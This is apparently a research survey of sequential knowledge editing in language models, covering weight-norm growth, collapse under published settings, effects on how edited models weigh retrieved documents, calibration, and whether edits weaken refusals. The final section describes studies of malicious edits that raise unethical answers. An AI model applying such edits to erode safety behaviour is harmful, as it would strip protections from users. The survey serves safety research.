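*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked the norms of Llama 3's weight matrices over 10,000 edits. A matrix's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the edited layers, the norm rose with every edit, reaching more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and twice the original with AlphaEdit, while the norms of the layers before and after did not change. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same steady rise with several editors that change weights and with fine-tuning confined to a few layers.

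The reason is easiest to see in ROME's update with C set to the identity matrix. Expanding the square gives

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖Wk*‖²) / ‖k*‖²

so the matrix grows whenever the new value v* is longer than the old value Wk*. A new value often has to be long, because it must outweigh whatever the rest of the model still contributes in favour of the old answer. The growth can also feed on itself. A larger matrix returns longer values, and if each new value exceeds the old one by a similar proportion, the increase compounds. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth for updates of this kind and confirms it in experiments.

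*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm of one matrix in GPT-J had risen about 200-fold, from 106 to 20,947. The sum of the absolute values of its entries had risen less than sixfold, so the growth must have been concentrated in a small fraction of the entries.

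It is less clear how growth in an edited matrix's norm harms the model. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges* found that the activations after the edited layers shrink as the norm grows. This is surprising because a layer adds its output to the hidden state, so an oversized matrix might be expected to make that layer's output outweigh the others'.

#### Limits on the growth

Liu and colleagues worked out how fast the norm can grow in the worst case, and this rate depends on how an editor treats earlier edits.

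| Treatment of earlier edits | Example | Upper limit on growth after t edits | Rise in that limit from 100 to 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | MEMIT in its basic form | proportional to t | 100 times |
| Protects their keys | AlphaEdit | proportional to 1 + log t | 1.8 times |
| Matches one joint batch | Liu and colleagues' editor | constant | none |

An editor that ignores earlier edits can make equally large changes every time. If an editor protects the keys of earlier edits, it has more keys to protect after each edit, so the largest change it can make shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of edits, and the sum of these changes grows roughly as log t.

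Liu and colleagues' own editor goes further and reproduces, after every edit, the matrix that one MEMIT batch of all the edits so far would have given. With equal weight on old and new keys, its rule is

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

Here Δₜ₋₁ is the total change so far, and rₜ is the gap between the wanted value and the original model's output for the key kₜ. Aₜ is the sum of kkᵀ over the old keys and all edited ones. Subtracting Δₜ₋₁kₜ accounts for what earlier edits already contribute at the new key. The editor must keep a copy of the original weights because it computes every key and gap from them.

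Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B by making 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time. MMLU was 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits and 70.5% at the end, which is strong evidence that sequential editing need not destroy general abilities. Edit success at the end was 91.3%, but only 49% of the edits worked when the prompt was reworded. The exact match with batch editing holds only if the edited layers are treated independently, though, whereas MEMIT recalculates each layer's input after changing the layer before it.

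The limits also assume that keys and gaps never exceed a fixed size. When a model is close to collapse, the gaps grow along with the weights, so the norm can grow faster than the linear limit in the table. In Liu and colleagues' runs with a version of MEMIT that protected earlier edits, the norm jumped at around 6,000 edits, as the model's ability to judge sentiment fell sharply.

#### Trimming each update

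RECT and PRUNE are simpler methods that trim the updates another editor has calculated. RECT, from Gu and colleagues' study of general abilities, sets the smallest entries of an update to zero. PRUNE limits the condition number of the edited matrix, which is roughly the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches an input. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), which introduced PRUNE, found that this number rises rapidly as edits accumulate, for every editor tested. When the condition number is high, a single update can disturb stored associations more, so the 201st edit is likely to do much more harm than the first.

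Trimming slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues proved that a trimmed editor has the same growth limit as the editor it is built on. They then applied RECT, PRUNE and two similar methods to a version of AlphaEdit that doesn't account for earlier edits. On Llama 3, all four delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

### The directions that carry general abilities

Zhang and colleagues offer a more specific account of why abilities disappear. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

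W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by a number σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. Together they are called the matrix's singular directions. The leading ones have the largest σ, so the matrix amplifies inputs along the leading v's most.

In one experiment on Llama 3, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the feed-forward matrices using only the terms with the largest singular values, which together made up 5% of the sum of all singular values. The model kept 62.6% of its original score on four language tasks, though some of that could come from guessing, since the tasks offer only two or three options. In another experiment, they added equal amounts of noise to different groups of directions. Performance fell sharply when the noise was in the leading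 directions but barely changed when it was in the weakest 30%.

Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, made in 20 updates of 100, the leading directions gradually turned until they were nearly perpendicular to their original positions. General abilities held steady for about ten updates and were almost gone after 20.

The noise experiment is good evidence that disturbing the leading directions causes damage, but it is less certain that this is how editing damages models. The leading part of the matrix as a whole changed sharply only after about the 15th update, when abilities had already been falling for several updates. Rotation and norm growth are also partly the same thing, because once the accumulated update is much larger than the original matrix, the update's own directions become the leading ones.

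Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, filters the update that any other editor produces. It selects the k leading terms of the original matrix whose σ's add up to a chosen share of the total, and puts their directions into the matrices Uₖ and Vₖ. It then replaces the update ΔW with

(I − UₖUₖᵀ) ΔW (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

The filter removes every part of the update that reads from a leading input direction or writes to a leading output direction. It is computed from the model's weights, so unlike AlphaEdit's projection, it needs no sample of text.

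On Llama 3, MEMIT alone destroyed nearly all general abilities within 3,000 edits, while editors combined with REVIVE preserved 86% of them on average after 10,000. In GPT-J, the norm that had risen 200-fold with MEMIT rose only from 106 to 163 with REVIVE. REVIVE also greatly improved edit success in runs of 20,000 CounterFact edits, though these were applied as 200 updates of 100 facts each, a milder test than Liu and colleagues' 10,000 separate updates. REVIVE preserved surrounding facts less well than general abilities. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT and REVIVE, Llama 3 scored 62% on neighbouring subjects, down from 90% before editing.

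### When published settings destroy the model

Anand's independent tests show that these results do not reliably carry over to other models. Anand applied 1,000 CounterFact edits with LoRA, and with MEMIT and AlphaEdit using the settings supplied with the EasyEdit software. In three of the five model-method pairs Anand counts, MMLU fell to about the 25% expected from guessing: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral-7B (24.3%) and an aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral (21.3%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. The five pairs apparently exclude Anand's test of a gentler LoRA setting, which left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged.

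AlphaEdit's failure is the most surprising, because its designers had reported that the model's abilities remained stable after three times as many edits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the official code and confirmed most of the original scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table compares their results with those of the other studies.

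| Study | Model | Facts per update | General abilities with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B) | 100 | Unchanged at 3,000 edits |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama 3 (8B) | 100 | Falling after about 5,000 edits; MMLU score from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B) | 100 | Complete collapse after 8,000 edits |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B, chat) | 1 | Sharp decline after about 2,000 edits |
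| Anand | Qwen2.5-7B (chat) | 100 | MMLU near chance at 1,000 edits |

The studies of Llama 3 agree fairly well that AlphaEdit works at the scale its designers tested and fails at several times that scale, or sooner if the facts arrive one by one. Anand's result doesn't fit this pattern, because 1,000 edits in batches of 100 are only ten updates, and Fang and colleagues made 30 updates without visible harm. Sampling error is also too small to explain the result, since Anand's MMLU scores move in steps of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of about 400 questions and a margin of error of roughly five points.

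Part of the gap may be due to chance. Anand applied the same 1,000 edits to Qwen in three different orders, and the final MMLU scores were 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.8%. Fewer, larger updates also did less damage. Two further runs, whose labels suggest batches of 200 and 50, scored 57.5% and 22.8% respectively. Even the best of these runs lost five points.

Anand also estimated the statistics of existing keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000. Anand argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between MEMIT and AlphaEdit because both use the same statistics, but they use them differently. MEMIT weights each direction by how much the sample uses it, whereas AlphaEdit classifies each direction as either free or not. A direction missing from a small sample would therefore get weak protection from MEMIT and none from AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's cut-off for a free direction is also a fixed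 number, while the typical size of the keys differs between models, so a cut-off that suits Llama 3 may classify too many directions as free in Qwen.

After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, Suresh and Hariharan measured 99.8% edit success, and locality (the score on neighbouring subjects) had fallen only from 84% to 80%. These results don't rule out wider damage, because both scores also stayed normal in Anand's broken models, and Suresh and Hariharan did not run the general tests on Qwen2.5-3B. Repeating Anand's runs with the full sample would show how much of the failure comes from the smaller sample.

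Suresh and Hariharan's other results suggest that AlphaEdit's effectiveness depends on the model's architecture. On Gemma 2 (2B), only 45% of edits succeeded. They suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step after the feed-forward network, which rescales the layer's output in a way the editing formula does not account for. Editing also failed on Phi-3, but that test was unsound because the unedited model gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris" as the capital of France.

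In Suresh and Hariharan's long runs, edit success in GPT-J was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. The 48.3% may be a measurement fault, since further edits are unlikely to restore thousands of lost ones. Edited models also wrote incoherent text even where their edit scores matched the original paper's, and Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the editing or the code caused this.

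### What the remedies protect

Corrected ROME, RECT and PRUNE limit an update regardless of what the affected weights do. REVIVE protects the leading singular directions, which Zhang and colleagues linked to tasks such as recognising paraphrases and judging grammar. They did not test whether refusals depend on the same directions or on weaker ones, which REVIVE allows edits to change.

AlphaEdit and Liu and colleagues' editor both protect keys sampled from ordinary text. AlphaEdit's all-or-nothing rule could be a disadvantage for safety behaviour. ROME and MEMIT give little protection to directions that a model uses mainly for dangerous requests, but AlphaEdit may treat them as entirely free and steer its updates into them. A developer could extend AlphaEdit's guarantee to refused requests by adding their keys to K₀. This would leave fewer free directions for new facts, and a request in an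 unfamiliar style might still fall outside the protected directions. Fang and colleagues suggest that null-space projection could improve a model's safety without harming its other abilities, but they did not test this.

Suresh and Hariharan measured refusals using XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3's score held steady until about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits and then dropped sharply. Its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, began to fall steeply at about the same point, from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by the end, so the model was probably losing its abilities in general, not refusals in particular. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which have had no safety training, stayed at roughly the same low XSTest score for most of the run. Llama 3 had fallen to their level by 10,000 edits.

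## Can an edited model keep its test scores and still judge evidence worse?

A model can keep its MMLU score after a thousand edits and still get worse at deciding whether to believe a document. The most direct evidence comes from Anand, whose runs also produced the models that collapsed under published settings. This matters because many deployed systems put retrieved documents in the prompt, so the model often has to choose between a passage and its own memory. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model still gives an edited fact when the prompt includes a distracting passage. Anand instead tested unedited facts. The edits give the model no reason to answer differently on these, so any change is a change in its behaviour.

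### Memory against a passage

Anand made CounterFact edits to the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, then asked it about subjects that appeared in none of the edits. Of 500 candidate questions, Anand kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three prompt templates. Each question q has two possible answers, the one the unedited model remembers and a competing one. With a passage c in the prompt, the measured quantity is

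M(q, c) = log P(competing answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

The two answers are equally likely when M = 0, and the remembered answer is about seven times as likely as the other when M = −2. Anand computed M before and after editing with the same question, passage and pair of answers, so any change in M comes from the edit to the weights.

One of the four kinds of passage agreed with the model's memory. The other three gave the competing answer as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or with unsupported authority. Anand reversed the sign of the margin M for the agreeing passage, so that a higher margin always means more trust in the passage's claim.

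The first of Anand's two measures is the standard deviation of these margins across questions, which can show changes that an average would miss. If editing moves one question's margin from −10 to −5 and another's from +10 to +5, the average stays at zero, but the model now distinguishes the two cases half as sharply. In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, the average margin for plain false claims fell by only 2.70, while the standard deviation fell from 12.08 to 5.56.

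### Answering only when confident

A smaller spread is not harmful in itself, because the model may still be most confident where it is right. The second measure tests whether it is. It assumes selective prediction, in which a system answers when it is confident and passes other questions to a person. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk as its error rate on those cases. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the area under this curve is the average error rate over evenly spaced levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

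Suppose a help desk system gets three of four questions right both before and after editing, but its wrong answer goes from being the one it is least confident about to the one it is most confident about.

| Questions answered, most confident first | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Average (area under the curve) | 0.06 | 0.52 |

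Overall accuracy is 75% in both cases, but the system can no longer avoid its mistake by not answering when its confidence is low. Anand uses the absolute value of the margin as the model's confidence. Halving every margin would not change the area, because the questions would stay in the same order.

### Results after 1,000 edits

The table shows Anand's main results. The spread is measured on plain false claims and given as a fraction of the unedited model's spread. Anand chose the gentle LoRA settings using only edit success and locality.

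| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00% | 39.2 | 0.46 | 0.124 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged, cut the spread by 36% and raised the area by 0.107. MEMIT had nearly the same effect on the spread and the area but lowered the MMLU score by about two points. In the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Anand estimates that overall accuracy understates the harm about threefold, which implies that the overall error rate rose by only about four points.

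Gentle LoRA lowered the median margin by 8.47, meaning the model relied more on its memory, while MEMIT raised it by 1.69, meaning the model relied more on the passages. Anand concludes that in both cases the model lost its ability to tell the situations apart.

Anand's regression on the changes in margin, which pools runs of 100 and 1,000 edits, supports this more directly than the spread does. According to its summed coefficients, gentle LoRA lowered trust in genuine updates by 8.8 and in unsupported authority by only 3.6. MEMIT raised trust in genuine updates by 1.8 and in unsupported authority by 3.6. Both editors therefore increased trust in unsupported authority relative to genuine updates. Random noise caused almost no such shift.

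### Why this is not simply general damage

To test whether any damage to a model would disturb its handling of documents, Anand added random noise at five strengths and plotted the rise in area against MMLU. The strongest noise cut MMLU to 37.25% but raised the area by 0.088, less than MEMIT did with MMLU at 60.50%. The editing methods also raised the area clearly more than noise that left MMLU at a similar level.

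Another noise run left the model with an MMLU score of 56.5%, slightly below MEMIT's. It reproduced most of MEMIT's shift in the median margin (1.25 against 1.69) but much less of its loss of spread. For plain false claims, MEMIT's spread ratio was 0.37 lower than the noise run's (95% interval 0.28 to 0.45). For passages that agreed with the model's memory, the two ratios did not differ reliably.

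A likely reason is that noise favours no particular answer, whereas every edit strengthens a new answer at the expense of a remembered one. Anand's questions measure that balance, while MMLU has no passages that contradict the model's memory. The experiments do not establish this mechanism, but they do show that MEMIT's changes to five layers work together. Applying the change to any one layer alone left the spread within 3% of normal, and removing any one layer's change undid about half of the effect.

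In the control with shuffled targets, 100 mismatched edits with aggressive LoRA cut the spread roughly in half, about as much as the intended edits did. Anand therefore treats the aggressive LoRA result as a side effect of fine-tuning rather than of the particular facts. The appendix lists no such control for gentle LoRA, so the same explanation may apply there. The distinction matters little to a developer, because the model handles documents worse either way.

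### When the model reads retrieved documents

Anand's margins compare two fixed answers, and a model that writes freely might behave differently, so a further test used a small search system. For each question, its collection held a correct, an outdated and an adversarial document, along with 600 unrelated ones. The system retrieved three documents per question only once, so every version of the model read the same three.

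The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits, accuracy fell to 45.4% with MEMIT and 47.1% with gentle LoRA. These percentages are consistent with a test of the same 174 questions, with 103 correct answers before editing, 79 after MEMIT and 82 after gentle LoRA. The unedited model had known all 174 answers without any documents, so the documents often misled it even before the edits.

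The test presented all three competing documents with every question, which makes it much harsher than ordinary use. Anand also reports no retrieval accuracy for the noise controls, so this test alone can't separate the effect of editing from general damage. Its results do agree with the margin measurements, since across five edited models, those with a larger rise in area also had lower retrieval accuracy.

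The margins were less useful for predicting which individual answers would fail. For gentle LoRA, the margin after editing ranked a failing fact above a sound one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For MEMIT, the figure was 51%, worse than the 60% obtained from the model's confidence before editing. A developer could use the margins to reject an edited model, but not to decide which of its answers to distrust.

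### How strong the evidence is

The MEMIT result is more convincing than the gentle LoRA result, which Anand calls the cleanest case, because MEMIT raised perplexity by less than two points. Gentle LoRA raised it from 9.8 to 29.0, mostly within the first 100 edits. The strongest noise raised perplexity to 26.0 and the area by 0.088, so at similar perplexity LoRA increased the area by only about 0.02 more than noise did.

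The large shift in LoRA's median margin is another difficulty, because a uniform preference for memory can change the area, contrary to Anand's reading that a preference plays no part. Suppose editing lowers the margins of two questions by 4, from −3 and +5 to −7 and +1. The gap between them is unchanged, but the model was more confident about the second question and is now more confident about the first. MEMIT's shift was much smaller, and noise nearly reproduced it.

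The unchanged MMLU score is also imprecise, because the test apparently had only about 400 questions. The model with the weakest noise scored 64.50%, higher than the unedited model, so changes of a point or two mean little. Gentle LoRA might have lowered the model's accuracy by a few points without this test detecting it. But a drop that small would not explain why noise that lowered MMLU by 25 points did less harm than gentle LoRA.

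The size of the effect is uncertain. On Mistral-7B, applying the same 1,000 gentle LoRA edits in three orders raised the area by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. All three rises are more than ten times the largest rise from noise, so the direction is clear. The appendix lists only one order for gentle LoRA on Qwen. MEMIT's two reported orders on Qwen gave similar rises of 0.102 and 0.107. The effect also appeared when the tested questions shared neither subjects nor relations with the edits (0.118), when Anand reworded the questions (0.135), and with ZsRE edits (0.074, from only 66 questions).

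The area tends to exaggerate because it gives too much weight to confident mistakes, as Traub and colleagues show. They propose dividing the number of mistakes by all cases instead of only the answered ones. In the help desk example, that version rises from 0.06 to 0.25 instead of 0.52. The error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions is easier to interpret, and its rise of 12.5 points is still large.

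These tests define good evidence somewhat artificially. The three conflicting passages assert the same answer, so only their wording separates a genuine update from a falsehood. Wording also strongly influences unedited models. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models follow a terse false statement less often than their base versions, but that both follow a coherent false passage 88% to 100% of the time. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that training after the initial text-prediction stage shifts the balance between memory and context in different directions in different model families. Editing is therefore one of several processes that can change how a model treats documents. Developers usually finish the others before they evaluate a model for release, but edits often come afterwards.

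The CounterFact edits also all inserted false facts. Anand did not compare them with edits that inserted true facts, so it is unclear whether falsehood contributed to the effect.

### Confidence in the edited facts

Editing can also leave a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy on the edited facts. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models with ROME, MEND and in-context editing. One of its scores amounts to average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative score means the model is underconfident.

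After ROME edits, the base version of Llama 3 (8B) gave the new answer to 69% of reworded prompts, but with an average probability of only about 55%, a score of −0.14. ROME lowered this score in all ten models on the same dataset, though sometimes only slightly, and Llama 3 had already scored −0.12 before editing. The two Qwen models had an accuracy of exactly 0% before editing, which looks like a fault in the test.

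The comparison is imperfect because Hasegawa and colleagues tested the old answers before editing and the new answers afterwards. The unedited models got at most 25% of the reworded prompts right. Since confidence can't fall below zero, their score could not be lower than −0.25, however underconfident they were, whereas an edited model with 69% accuracy could score as low as −0.69.

In-context editing lowered the score in nine of the ten models without changing the weights, so damage to the weights can't be the whole cause. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit counts as finished once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, and that nothing makes that probability match the answer's accuracy. Training on human preferences tends to make models overconfident, which partly offset the underconfidence from editing in chat models. Where underconfidence remains, a help desk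 that gives a model's answer only when its probability is above a set level would send correct answers to human staff.

Passages can also easily overturn an edited fact. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, the chat version of Llama 3 chose the new answer 79.4% of the time after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. That share fell to 5.9% when the model first read a passage, written by the unedited model from memory, that supported the old answer. The unedited model chose the new answer 14.0% of the time when given the same passages, so AlphaEdit had made the model more responsive to evidence against the edit. With two other editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, the share after reading the passages was close to the unedited model's.

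Training with LoRA can instead make a model more confident. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught the chat version of Llama 3.1 (8B) up to 3,000 facts that it had not known. The facts came from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, so unlike CounterFact's, they were not deliberately false. The model became more confident and seldom declined to answer. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, also fell as the number of new facts grew. The model may have become less cautious because every training example paired a question with a direct answer, never with an admission of ignorance.

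A developer who sets a confidence threshold before editing should therefore check it again afterwards. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, found a similar problem during ordinary training. They compared saved versions of the same model and looked at questions that one version got right and another got wrong. On *Jeopardy* questions, a common confidence estimate for the 8-billion-parameter Marin model separated right from wrong answers almost as well as an estimator trained on those versions (0.886 against 0.890, where 0.5 is chance). On the questions where the model's knowledge had changed, the common estimate scored 0.760 and the trained estimator 0.825.

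## Do fact edits weaken refusals and other safety behaviour?

No published experiment shows that ordinary fact edits make a model refuse less while its other abilities stay intact, but researchers have hardly looked for this effect. The main evidence that editing harms safety comes from tests that do not measure refusals. The largest losses of safety followed edits whose content was harmful, so a developer can learn little from them about the effect of ordinary corrections, such as updating a prime minister's name.

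### Safety tests that leave out refusals

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li and colleagues conclude that even a few dozen edits can compromise a model's safety. They base this on two tests of the Llama 2 and Mistral models from their CounterFact runs. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and the model has to rate the true answer to each above the false ones. ToxiGen presents statements about groups of people, and the model has to classify each as hateful or harmless. Neither test contains requests that a safe model should refuse, so a model could stop refusing altogether and keep both scores. The model also doesn't write anything in these tests, which score only the probabilities it gives to fixed answers.

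The table sets some of the Llama 2 results beside the MMLU scores listed for the same models.

| Llama 2 (7B) | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, unedited | 30.2% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| Chat, 50 ROME edits | 25.0% | 49.6% | 27.0% |
| Chat, 100 ROME edits | 29.7% | 51.4% | 0.1% |
| Chat, 100 MEMIT edits | 24.7% | 49.0% | 44.9% |
| Base, unedited | 25.2% | 42.8% | 45.9% |
| Base, 100 ROME edits | 27.3% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
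| Base, 100 MEMIT edits | 19.2% | 43.2% | 44.3% |

The fall on TruthfulQA after 50 ROME edits coincides with a general loss of ability. The MMLU scores listed for the chat model after ROME edits probably belong to the base model, but Mistral's chat version shows the same pattern, falling from 39.2% to 26.4% on TruthfulQA and from 53.5% to about 41% on MMLU. After 100 ROME edits, when Llama 2 could no longer answer MMLU questions, its TruthfulQA score was almost back to normal. Li and colleagues suspect that this rebound reflects severe disruption of the model's knowledge. Collapsed models in their table score from 23% to 30% on TruthfulQA, which is barely distinguishable from the unedited chat model's score.

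ToxiGen is even less informative. Two scores, 43.33% and 56.67%, recur among badly damaged models. They add up to 100%, as they would if some models labelled every statement "hateful" and others labelled every statement "harmless". None of the four unedited models reached 56.67%, so one of these constant answers would have beaten them all. The highest score in the table, 58.4%, came from a Mistral chat model after 100 MEMIT edits, when it also scored zero on MMLU. The scores also don't fit the 940 questions that the paper lists for ToxiGen. No whole number out of 940 gives 43.33%, but 354 out of 817 does, and 817 is the size of TruthfulQA.

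Some rows look like copying errors. For base Llama 2, the PMET scores from 1 to 100 edits match the ROME scores on both safety tests, apart from one difference in the last digit. But after 100 edits the PMET model still scored 45.9% on MMLU, while the ROME model scored 0.1%, so it seems unlikely that their safety scores were nearly identical.

The most telling result came after 100 MEMIT edits, when the chat model preferred the true answer on 202 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, down from 247 before editing. The standard error of the original score is √(0.302 × 0.698 / 817), or about 1.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 5.5-point fall. MMLU fell by only 0.3 points. The real loss may be nearer two points, because the model scored 47% after a single MEMIT edit, which suggests that the unedited model was tested under slightly different conditions. Even two points is small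 compared with the fall on TruthfulQA.

However, the fall probably doesn't reflect a loss of safety training, because the base model, which has had none, lost slightly more (six points). After editing, the base model scored 19.2%, lower than any collapsed model in the table, so it had come to favour the false answers rather than just guessing. The edits may have caused this, since they were a hundred false statements, but Li and colleagues did not compare them with true ones. If the effect is real, it concerns truthfulness and doesn't show whether edits weaken refusals.

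Newer editors do not consistently lower TruthfulQA scores. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 facts into the chat version of Llama 3 (8B) with a dozen methods. Their own method, also called CrispEdit, fine-tunes the model but changes the weights only in directions that hardly affect its performance on a reference sample of text. Adam-NSCL, an older method, avoids the directions in which the sample's activations vary most. The table shows results for CounterFact. Another language model judged edit success from complete answers, which is stricter than the usual scoring.

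| Editor | Edit success | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Following instructions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 50.7% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 49.6% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 41.5% | 47.4% | 32.9% | 37.5% |
| Adam-NSCL | 19.1% | 57.1% | 68.6% | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| UltraEdit | 18.1% | 49.2% | 69.2% | 68.6% | 74.0% |
| CrispEdit | 79.4% | 49.5% | 69.3% | 67.5% | 76.5% |

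After MEMIT's edits, the model could no longer do arithmetic or recall any of the edited facts, yet its TruthfulQA score was practically unchanged. The Adam-NSCL model had the best TruthfulQA score, although it had largely stopped following instructions. AlphaEdit's TruthfulQA score fell nine points, well outside the standard error (at most 3.5 points for 200 questions), but its other scores fell much further. CrispEdit is the only editor in the table that wrote most of the facts and kept all the other scores close to normal. That is encouraging for truthfulness, but none of the five tests of other behaviour contains dangerous requests.

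### Refusals after ordinary edits

Suresh and Hariharan's long AlphaEdit runs seem to include the only test of refusals after ordinary fact edits. Their detailed scores for Llama 3 (8B) on XSTest, which mixes dangerous and harmless requests, are less steady than the overall trend suggests (on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Edits | XSTest | MMLU | BoolQ (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
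| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 6,000 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 7,000 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Over the first 3,000 edits, the XSTest score fell by 0.14 while MMLU hardly changed, which is consistent with a selective weakening of refusals. But the score was back at 0.84 after 5,000 edits, when the model's other abilities were already declining, so the drop may be noise in a single run.

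Llama 3's score was 0.33 at every measurement from 6,000 edits onwards. Suresh and Hariharan report F1 scores, which combine how often a verdict is right with how many of the relevant cases it catches. If a model treats every prompt alike, and half the test prompts should be refused, the verdict it always gives is right half the time and catches every relevant case, for an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 2/3. The verdict it never gives has an F1 of zero, so the average is 1/3. A model would therefore score 0.33 whether it refused everything or nothing, and the published figures do not show which Llama 3 was doing. The other three models in the study started at about 0.4, so a drop to 0.33 would be small for them.

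The earlier dip is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could mean fewer refusals of dangerous requests or more refusals of harmless ones. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of models made smaller by removing layers, includes a case where a combined score would miss large changes in both kinds of refusal. An intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After the researchers removed layers and retrained the model by one method, it refused 50% and 6%. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the intact model would have behaved correctly on 73% and the smaller one on 72%.

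No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether making thousands of harmless fact edits with a recent editor causes a current model to refuse fewer dangerous requests. This is the main gap in the evidence on editing and safety. Designers of editors test for other effects. For example, *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) tests a model's language, knowledge, mathematics and coding over the course of 10,000 edits. Research on editing and safety mostly concerns edits that target safety. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines malicious edits, and *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) examines edits meant to make a model less abusive.

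The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers already have refusal benchmarks, which *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) defines as sets of harmful questions to which refusal is the only safe response. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing fine-tuned models, reports how many such requests a model answers alongside its general abilities, averaged over three runs. An editing experiment could use the same measures and add harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It would also need a control with random noise of matched size, like Anand's. With 500 dangerous requests, the standard error for a model that refuses 90% of them is 1.3 points, so the experiment could detect a fall of five points.

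### Edits with harmful content

Safety losses are easier to find when the edit contains content a safe model would refuse to provide. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make single edits of this kind to the chat version of Llama 2 (7B). They then asked the model other sensitive questions and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were unethical.

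After an edit about fake news, the share of unethical answers rose from 30% to 66% on other questions about fake news and from 30% to 35% on other topics. The average share over edits on six sensitive topics rose from 28% to 59% on the topic of the edit and from 31% to 34% on other topics. In a second set of questions, on ten broader subjects such as history and medicine, the share rose only from 22% to 25% on the subject of the edit.

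ROME ties each edit to a subject, so this pattern is expected. The results are therefore better evidence of leakage around the edited subject than of a general loss of safety.

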